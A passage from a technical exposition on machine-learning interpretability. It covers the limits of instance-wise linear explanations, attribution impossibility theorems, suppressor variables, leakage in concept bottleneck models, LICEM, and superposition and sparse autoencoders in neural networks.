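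The coefficients are easy to explain in the Beijing example because the two contextual variables can be plotted on a map. With 20 features and 10 contextual variables, there are 200 relationships between coefficients and contextual variables to describe, not counting interactions among the contextual variables. Fitting a surrogate model to the network would simplify these relationships, but the surrogate could be wrong.

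For the loan model, a complete explanation is short. If *south* is 1 in the southern postcode and 0 in the northern one, the score is

2 · income − income · south

Ben now has a contribution of −50 from the product of his income and postcode. But this is a single equation for everyone, with an interaction term like those in MELD 3.0. If a person can read the whole rule that sets the coefficients, the model is often a global one again, and the network was used to represent relationships too complicated for such a rule.

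### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant may want to know what income would be enough for a larger loan. Solving the current equation for income gives the right answer if income affects neither the coefficients nor the intercept. Otherwise the answer can be badly wrong.

Suppose the coefficient of income in the north drops from 2 to 1.5 for incomes above 60. Ana has a score of 100 and needs 120. According to her equation, an income of 60 is enough, so she finds a job that pays 64 and expects a score of 128. Her actual score is 96, which is lower than before.

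A feature's coefficient alone may not show whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output, because the increase can also change the coefficients and the intercept. Unless the model's design restricts these changes, increasing a feature with a large positive coefficient can still lower the output.

### Impossibility results for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result for methods that explain a trained model by giving each feature a contribution. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

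- *Completeness*: the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline cases.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

For example, the one-feature model f(x) = x² − x has an output of 0 and a slope of 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's contribution to equal this output minus the baseline's output. The contribution is therefore +0.25 with a single baseline case at x = 0.5, 0 with one at x = 0, and −0.75 with one at x = −0.5. The model behaves the same way near x = 1 each time, but many readers would take these contributions to mean that raising x helps, does nothing or hurts, respectively.

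The proof generalises this. Whether the model rises or falls with the feature near the input, or behaves in some other way there, one can change the function further away until its average over the baseline cases produces any chosen contribution. A rising model and a falling model can therefore give the feature the same contribution, and nobody can tell from that number which model produced it.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within an interval around the input and that some baseline cases lie outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second assumption, but linear models don't.

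Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the contributions to decide whether a model rises or falls has no better guarantee than a coin flip. Its guaranteed success rates for rising models and for falling models add up to at most 100%. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect. By the theorem, this inference is not generally valid.

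This is a worst-case result, and the explanations might work better on trained networks used in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanations predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

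Fokkema and colleagues had proved that stable explanations must fail for some inputs, whereas this theorem applies to any input that meets its assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can solve the problem.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not directly cover the coefficients of an instance-wise linear model, because these depend on how the model computes its output and can differ between two models with identical outputs. But if the coefficients can vary freely with the features, they also fail to determine how the output responds when a feature changes.

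The reliable alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to at least one of ten features, with no false alarms. Their example assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A specific question takes far fewer runs. Ana would have needed only one to find out what score to expect with an income of 64.

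### A large coefficient for an unrelated variable

A coefficient can describe the model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age.

To put numbers on this, suppose normal blood pressure is 100 + 0.5 · age and the risk of the disease depends only on how far a person is above normal. The ideal score is then

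blood pressure − 0.5 · age − 100

| Age | Blood pressure | Contribution of blood pressure | Contribution of age | Intercept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | +130 | −20 | −100 | 10 |
| 80 | 150 | +150 | −40 | −100 | 10 |

Old and young people are equally likely to have the disease, so the negative coefficient on age does not mean that ageing protects against it. Age is in the equation only because it removes an irrelevant part of the blood pressure reading. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*.

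A feature can improve a weighted sum's predictions by adding information about the outcome or by cancelling noise in another feature, and its coefficient does not show which. Nonlinearity does not cause this problem, since even the best possible linear model has it. Each separate equation in an instance-wise linear model can have it too.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers that a classifier can give weight to a sensor that records no brain signal. They imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of the same size.

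In another of their examples, the sensor unrelated to the experimental condition gets the larger weight. The first sensor averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Because the noise in the two sensors is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for the first sensor, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for their weighted sum.

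The size of a suppressor's weight depends on the data. In a two-feature model of this kind, its weight relative to the informative feature's is −c · s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of that noise. This relative weight is small if the noise is weakly correlated, but it has no upper limit. The 2024 paper also lists LIME, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

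For auditors, this creates the opposite risk to the one in the loan example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a case in which a medical model may have a large coefficient for sex only because a blood marker has different normal values in men and women. Removing the coefficient to make the model look fairer would make the diagnosis less accurate.

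Suppressors also make it harder to say how the score responds when a feature changes. If a clerk changes a patient's age from 40 to 50 in the record, the score falls by 5. If the patient actually gets ten years older, normal blood pressure also rises by 5, so the score stays the same. We can't learn from either result how to prevent the disease. Haufe and colleagues point out that a treatment can change a symptom, and with it the model's output, without affecting the underlying condition.

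A partial remedy is to report how each feature varies with the model's output. For a linear model, this is the covariance between the two, which is zero if they have no linear relationship. The covariances for the two sensors in the 2013 paper are 2.67 and 0, so the unrelated sensor is given no importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) obtains the same result for a similar example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the method removes suppressors completely for one common linear classifier trained without a penalty, but claims only that it mitigates them in linear models generally.

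But the covariances no longer show how the model arrives at its output. They also require many cases, whereas an instance-wise linear equation applies to one, so someone would have to decide which other cases are similar enough to include.

### What people do with a visible equation

Readers may also misuse an equation that is correct and simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The smaller version of the model was

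price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups saw a model with two or eight features, either with its coefficients or as a black box, and the fifth had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

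People who saw the two-feature equation guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups did. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower, a figure calculated from the published test statistics. People who saw eight coefficients guessed least accurately, even compared with people who saw no coefficients.

Understanding the model better did not help people use it better. On typical apartments, they would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions. Those who saw the two-feature equation did not follow the model's predictions significantly more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box.

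The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted an implausible $1.5 million. People who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who saw a black box, even though the visible equation, which added $350,000 per bathroom, should have made the error easy to explain. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000. In a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, it was about 0.34 standard deviations.

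In a third experiment, 999 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this with 800 new participants, half of whom saw a warning about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

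The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so specialists might do better. But the conditions were also favourable, because the equation was the same for every apartment and participants practised on several examples. In a pilot study, people who saw the two-feature equation made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. Readers of an instance-wise linear model could not rely on this, because the coefficients might differ for the next apartment.

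## Variables, image regions and named concepts as features

A reader can understand a weighted sum only as well as its features. In the extreme case mentioned earlier, the only feature is the model's whole output, h(x) = f(x), with a coefficient of 1, so the reader learns nothing from the sum.

Less extreme versions are harder to spot. The bank in the previous section multiplied income by 2 in the northern postcode and by 1 in the southern one. It could instead define a feature called "adjusted income", which doubles the income of northern applicants, and give it a coefficient of 1 everywhere. Ana and Ben, who both earn 50, would still score 100 and 50. But an auditor who compared coefficients across groups would find no difference, because the feature would now depend on the postcode instead of the coefficient.

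People also move complexity into features for good reasons, such as improving accuracy. The linear model that Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 8.00% with pixels as features, and 2.98% with features that summarise the directions of edges in each part of the image. In each case, the coefficients were the same for every image, so the improvement came from the features, and a reader would have to understand those features to understand the model.

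### Criteria for an understandable feature

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that features should preserve the relevant information in the input, be few and not overlap, and have a meaning that people grasp immediately. Their examples for images of tumours are the ruggedness, irregularity and elongation of the tissue, which doctors already look for. Only the requirement of a meaning can rule out using the model's output f(x) as the single feature, because f(x) preserves everything the prediction needs and a single feature can't overlap with another.

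A familiar name doesn't supply that meaning. If f predicts loan defaults, its output is a "credit risk", a phrase most applicants know, but they can't work out its value from their application. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo et al., 2022) distinguishes three properties: a feature is *simulatable* if its user knows enough to recompute it from the raw data, *readable* if its description uses words the user knows, and *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity the user can reason about.

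| Possible feature in a loan model | Tied to a measurement | Familiar name | Applicant can recompute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standardised logarithm of income | Yes | No | Only with the formula, average and spread |
| "Financial stability", a mix of income, savings and years in a job | Indirectly | Yes | Only with the formula |
| "Credit risk", the output of the model itself | Indirectly | Yes | No |

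Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a similar distinction. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. Heavily engineered or anonymous features have no such explanation, so a linear equation that uses them is not decomposable.

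The criteria often conflict, because a nonlinear effect complicates either the feature or its coefficient. Suppose a credit score contains the term 8 · ln(income), and the logarithm of income has a mean of 10.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised logarithm has a coefficient of 4 for everyone, but its values are hard to read. An income of $50,000 becomes 0.44, which contributes about 1.8 points. If the feature is income in dollars, its value is easy to read, but its coefficient depends on the person's income. An extra $1,000 adds about 0.16 points at an income of $50,000 and about 0.08 at $100,000.

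Zytek and colleagues consider standardised features "almost never interpretable" and recommend converting them back before anyone sees them. The bank could show the applicant "$50,000: +1.8 points", which is readable, but the applicant would still need the formula or a curve to see how the income becomes 1.8 points.

Using fewer features can make them harder to trace to the original data. In a project on online courses, Zytek and colleagues found broad features such as "participation" more useful than the many measurements behind them. In a project on complications after heart surgery, clinicians found some summary features harder to interpret than the original signals. They found an average heart rate more useful when it was shown next to the recording it came from.

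Overlapping features make the coefficients ambiguous. If a model of bird species has the features "black" and "dark-coloured", both equal 1 for every black bird, so coefficients of 3 and 0 give such a bird the same score as coefficients of 1 and 2. A global model uses the same coefficients for every bird, so data on birds that are dark but not black can show which pair is right. An instance-wise model may use different coefficients for those birds, so their data may not resolve the ambiguity.

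People may also want features they can act on or correct. An applicant can try to raise their income but cannot lower their age, though both features are easy to understand. A doctor who sees that a model has misread "bone spur" on an X-ray can correct that feature, but would not know how to correct thousands of pixels.

### Whose understanding counts

One view is that understandability is a property of the feature itself. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term even briefly. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features as ones that humans had selected or engineered, or gave a similar definition.

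Their own work with child welfare screeners counts against this definition. The screeners used a linear model with more than 400 features, all made by hand and described in plain language, yet most of their confusion and distrust came from the features. Some of the wording was awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another feature, missing birth dates for both parents, was easy to understand, but an expert could not imagine why it should lower a child's risk.

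Other researchers consider the audience more important. A liver specialist can reason about the logarithm of creatinine, but most patients can't. The task also matters, even among experts. Security analysts who had to decide how to respond to a suspected attack found the raw network logs more useful than the model's features, such as the number of failed requests, because they needed to see which websites a computer had tried to contact. A developer trying to improve the same model would care more about the features it uses.

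The evidence favours judging features for a particular reader and task. But if nobody can trace how a model computes a feature, choosing a different audience doesn't fix that. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, also note that tailoring features requires a person to take part, so developers can't automate it for large numbers of explanations.

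### Words and table columns

Developers therefore often use features that a program can produce automatically, such as LIME's indicators of whether a word or image region is present.

This works best for text, because most text models accept inputs of any length and a program can delete a word. But someone still has to choose the components. In the earlier example, Kernel SHAP divided the score of "not good" into −3 for "not" and +1 for "good". If the two words form a single feature, that feature contributes −2. The puzzling positive contribution of "good" disappears, but the explanation no longer shows that the model treats "good" as positive elsewhere.

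A table's columns are the obvious features, but LIME usually records only whether a number falls into the same range as in the case being explained. Sokol and Flach point out that this merges all the other ranges into one, even if the model treats them very differently.

Suppose a model outputs 0 for products with little sugar, 1 for those with a medium amount and 2 for those with a lot, and the product being explained has a medium amount. With this single feature, the fitted coefficient is the average output inside the medium range minus the average output outside it.

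| Samples outside the range | Average output outside | Coefficient of "medium sugar" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of low and high | 1 | 0 |
| Three high for every low | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Three low for every high | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The sign depends on which samples the program happens to draw, even though the model and the product stay the same. Sokol and Flach derive this dependence for two features and warn that people could use it to manipulate explanations.

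They suggest choosing the ranges with a decision tree, so that each range contains cases with similar outputs. In a test on Boston house prices, which used the real prices instead of a model's predictions, a tree needed 80 regions to outperform 441 regions formed from quartiles. However, the tree's boundaries may mean little to a reader. Zytek and colleagues prefer ranges that people already use. Child welfare screeners relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, and a forester would recognise "foothills" more easily than "2,525 to 3,192 metres".

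### Image regions and the meaning of "absent"

Single pixels make poor features, so LIME divides an image into regions of similar colour. The program that draws the regions doesn't identify objects, so a region can contain half an ear and some of the background. Sokol and Flach say that regions usually make more sense if they follow whole objects or if the user draws them.

The division into regions also changes the contributions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" when at least one ear is visible and 0 otherwise. If one region contains both ears, hiding it lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the region seems decisive. If each ear has its own region, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Shapley values would give each ear 0.5.

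Hiding a region also means choosing what to put in its place, because most image models can't process an image with missing pixels. LIME usually uses the region's average colour, which can leave much of the picture recognisable. Sokol and Flach show a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When all regions but one were filled with their average colours, the probability was still 77%, but it fell to 9% when the same regions were filled with black. If the contributions of the hidden regions had to add up to the change, they would total 6 percentage points with the average colours and 74 with black.

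The two researchers found the same on a larger scale when they divided 100 photographs into between 5 and 40 regions and hid more and more of the regions, using eight kinds of colouring. Average colours changed the network's predictions least, and the difference from the other colourings grew as the regions became smaller. Small regions tend to be nearly uniform, so their average colour is close to the original colours.

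Fixed colours such as black, white and pink had similar effects on average, but they may not be neutral for every model. The wolf classifier in the LIME experiment relied on snow, so white patches might have raised its score for "wolf". Readers therefore need to know what replaced a region to interpret a statement such as "this region contributed 0.3".

### Concept bottleneck models

A region marks where something is in an image but not what it is. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) uses features with names, such as "black wings" for a bird. Koh and colleagues set out its modern form in 2020. A concept encoder computes a score ĉ for each concept, and a second part, the label predictor, sees only these scores. If the label predictor is linear, the output is

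w · ĉ(x) + b

with the same coefficients w for every input. This is a global linear model whose complexity is all in its features.

CBMs need training data in which someone has labelled the concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the three ways of training them that Koh and colleagues introduced:

- *Independent*: the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, separately from the encoder.
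- *Sequential*: the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores.
- *Joint*: both learn together by minimising λ · (concept error) + (label error). With λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary neural network.

A person can also *intervene* on a CBM by replacing a wrong concept score with the right one, which updates the prediction.

The bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy if the concepts leave out something important. For instance, a model without the concept "scales" may struggle to recognise reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a CBM with only 22 concepts, trained independently on photographs of birds. It identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model that could also use other information from the photographs reached 73.3%.

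### How concept scores leak the answer

Joint training can lead the encoder to put extra information into the concept scores, which researchers call *leakage*. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate it on a task with two concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one is present. The invented numbers in this table show the same effect.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Right answer | Leaky score for concept 1 | 10 · score − 2.5 |
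|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 | +1.5 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 | +6.5 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 | +6.5 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the encoder is right about concept 1 every time. But its score also encodes the answer, because 0.1 and 0.4 both mean "absent" yet lead to different predictions. A linear equation can get every case right from this score alone, but not from the true value of concept 1. A reader would see only that concept 1 is absent in the first two cases, and could not tell why the predictions differ.

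Parisini and colleagues define leakage with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where y is the answer, ĉ the predicted score and c the true value of the concept. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits about the answer, and the leaky score provides 0.81. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, as this one does about concept 2.

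Leakage can make interventions dangerous. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may learn to encode information about the spread in the score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then erase that information too, changing the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

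Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents the label predictor from using such differences. An independently trained model with rounded scores has no leakage by definition, but it loses accuracy if the concepts are incomplete. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. They are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be even less interpretable than CBMs because the lists allow more leakage.

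Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, so researchers have proposed other tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted concept scores. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on information theory, which they validated mainly on synthetic data.

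A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs in a single training run. The concept embedding model leaked nearly twice as much information about the task as the plain CBM (0.098 against 0.052). ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always harmful. Real concept lists are rarely complete, so a model often can't be accurate without leakage. The paper calls leakage *benign* if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

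The more accurate bird model in that paper adds 500 unnamed features to the 22 concepts. An extra term in its training penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values, which encourages the model to use the concepts as labelled. The model predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM without leakage, and its accuracy rose when people corrected them. Of the five features with the largest weights for each species, this model and the CBM shared 4.3 on average. Two leak-free models from different training runs shared 4.5. When the model was trained without the extra term, the overlap with the CBM was 2.0.

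This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts much as a leak-free model does. But large weights are only part of a weighted sum. Even with all 22 concepts corrected, the leak-free model was less accurate than the other model after several corrections, so the unnamed features must matter a great deal. Since nobody can read them, they work like an intercept that changes with the image:

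score = (contributions of the 22 concepts) + (everything else)

Espinosa Zarlenga defends such an explanation as useful although it is partial. That seems right if the reader also learns how large "everything else" is. The defence is weaker when the leakage is inside a named score, as in the table above, because the contribution listed under the concept's name then partly comes from something else.

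### A linear equation over named concepts

Another way to recover accuracy is to let the coefficients change with the input. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, do this in a model called LICEM. For each text and each class i, it computes

score_i = Σⱼ w_ij ĉⱼ + b_i

where ĉⱼ is the predicted score of concept j. A large language model first encodes the text as a list of numbers. LICEM derives an embedding for each concept from this list, and small networks turn the embeddings into the weights and the intercept. Training penalises large weights and intercepts, though only very lightly.

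One example is a review of a drug that works but has side effects. A fixed linear equation rates the review as negative because side effects usually go with bad reviews. The reviewer says, however, that most other medications have the same side effects. LICEM therefore gives side effects a small coefficient, which a reader can understand from the text, and correctly predicts a positive review.

On restaurant reviews with human concept labels, LICEM was 89.9% accurate, compared with 88.8% for a black-box network on the same encoded text and 71.4% for a CBM with fixed coefficients. The CBM's result varied by almost 10 points between training runs, so not all of the gap comes from the fixed coefficients. Replacing wrong concepts with correct ones improved LICEM's accuracy on all three datasets with human labels.

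The choice of concept names affects the explanation. The restaurant concepts are "good food", "good service", "good ambiance" and "good noise". If the service is bad, "good service" is 0 and contributes nothing, whatever its weight. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version, includes an example in which a reviewer praises the food but complains about the noise and about feeling rushed. The printed equation is just "+1 Good Food". With a concept called "bad service", the complaint about being rushed could have had its own term.

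In a survey of 46 people, both machine learning experts and non-experts found LICEM's explanations plausible more often than those of a competing method that produces logical rules. Nearly 80% of the experts preferred LICEM's explanations. Participants could usually infer the predicted class from the explanation. The survey did not test whether the explanations accurately described the model. De Santis and colleagues warn that equations with many concepts or classes may overwhelm readers.

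### Concepts named by a language model

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. In one version of LICEM, a language model both generates the concepts and labels whether each one is present in a text. Its labels matched human labels better than the predictions of encoders trained on human labels did for restaurant and drug reviews, but clearly worse for Italian social media comments.

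Good labels don't prevent leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the images or the answers. If a model retrained on the shuffled labels still predicts well, it must be getting the answer some other way. Another test replaces a model's concept scores with the true values and checks whether accuracy drops. The paper finds strong leakage in label-free CBMs, a design that needs no human concept labels, because their label predictor uses small differences in the scores to predict the answer. It finds no sign of leakage in its own model.

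In the version of LICEM with concepts from a language model, each concept is either "yes" or "no", so the scores can't carry extra information in their decimals. But information about the answer can still enter through the coefficients. The table gives accuracy in percent when the language model supplies the concepts.

| Texts | Concepts | Classes | Black box | Fixed coefficients | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
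| Restaurant reviews | 4 | 3 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 2 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| General questions | 6 | 50 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 80.0 |
| Banking queries | 4 | 77 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.3 |

On the reviews, fixed coefficients do fairly well, so the concepts themselves provide much of the information needed for classification. Fixed coefficients are more limited on the banking queries, where the four concepts are whether a message mentions a transaction, describes a problem, refers to an account, or asks for help. Four yes-or-no features have only 16 combinations, so a fixed rule can distinguish at most 16 of the 77 classes. If all classes were equally common, such a rule could be right at most 21% of the time.

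LICEM classifies 89.3% of messages correctly, so it must separate the classes mostly through its coefficients and intercepts, which it computes from the encoded message. Two messages that contain the same four concepts can be classified differently, and the features don't explain why. Although each feature has a clear name and each equation is exact, the equations don't explain why the model predicted one kind of request rather than another.

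## Features learned by a neural network

LICEM and concept bottleneck models start from concepts that already have names. Researchers can also take a trained network, look for the features it already computes, and name them afterwards.

### Why single neurons make poor features

A network's units, also called *neurons*, could serve as the features, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If that neuron contributed 2 points to a prediction, a reader would not know which of the four was responsible.

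Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they arise because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets its own *direction*, a combination of neuron values. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

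*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced superposition in small networks that had to represent five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. It represented four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Rare features seldom interfere with each other because they seldom occur together.

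Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron that helps to predict which of four equally common words comes next. If it fires only before the first word, three equally likely words remain in the other cases, and the average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires before either of the first two words, two equally likely words always remain, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. This is one reason the researchers stopped trying to train language models with readable neurons and looked for directions instead.

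### Three colours in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with two neurons that represent three colours. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A mixture is represented by the sum of the colour directions, each multiplied by the amount of that colour. A dark red, with one third of the maximum red and nothing else, gives (0.33, 0). A salmon with full red and two thirds of the maximum green and blue gives the same values, because 1 − 0.33 − 0.33 = 0.33 and the second coordinates of green and blue cancel. Adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change either value, so white and black also have the same representation.

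The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be present at once. The values (0.33, 0) then always mean dark red.

Reading the amounts back is still imprecise. A simple method multiplies the neuron values by each direction, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. For pure red, this correctly gives 1, 0 and 0. For yellow, which is full red plus full green, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right colours but half the right amounts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in trained toy models, where the nonlinear step suppresses small interference but also shrinks the remaining values.

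### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns them from the network's *activations*, the list of values x that one layer computes for one token. It has an encoder and a decoder:

1. The encoder computes the value of each feature i as fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where wᵢ is a list of weights, and b and cᵢ are constants.
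2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction.
3. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first part of this loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most features to zero for any given token. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving a feature's values and doubling the length of its direction. Many newer designs, called TopK, have no penalty and keep only the k largest values.

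The set of directions is called a *dictionary*, and the SAE's designer chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion data points, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They used a simple encoder because a more powerful method might find features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot access.

### From a feature to a label

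A new SAE feature is a number and a direction with no label, so researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automate this step. They run a model on 10 million tokens, show a second language model 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it to describe the feature. In their example, the passages contain phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

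A label based on the passages with the highest feature values tends to be precise but miss weaker uses, while one based on passages from the whole range can be too vague.

Another language model then scores the label by using it to predict what the feature does in new text. Paulo and colleagues compare several ways of doing this, including these four:

| Method | Task for the scoring model |
|---|---|
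| Simulation | Predict the feature's value at each token |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide in which passages the marked tokens are the ones that activate it |
| Intervention | Judge how much better the label fits text generated while researchers alter the feature |

A label that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Intervention scoring helps with features that are easier to describe by their effects. For example, one feature made a model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern.

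Automated labelling began with neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but its explanations were worse than human ones.

Scores can also miss a feature's second meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test passages would probably contain neither, so it could not show that the label "Socrates" is incomplete.

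### Evidence for learned features

Some features behave as their labels suggest. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets. Features for opening brackets raise its value, and features for closing brackets lower it. In one test sequence, at a position after an inner pair of brackets had closed, the largest positive contribution was 314% of the feature's final value. Negative contributions, mostly from the closing bracket, cancelled about two thirds of that contribution.

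Interventions, such as the "Aunt Sally" experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, give more direct evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites other successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each of these studies examines a single example.

One way to test whether an SAE's features are arbitrary is to retrain it and see whether they change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

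Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns. For example, 38.9% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to ordinary text that had been encoded.

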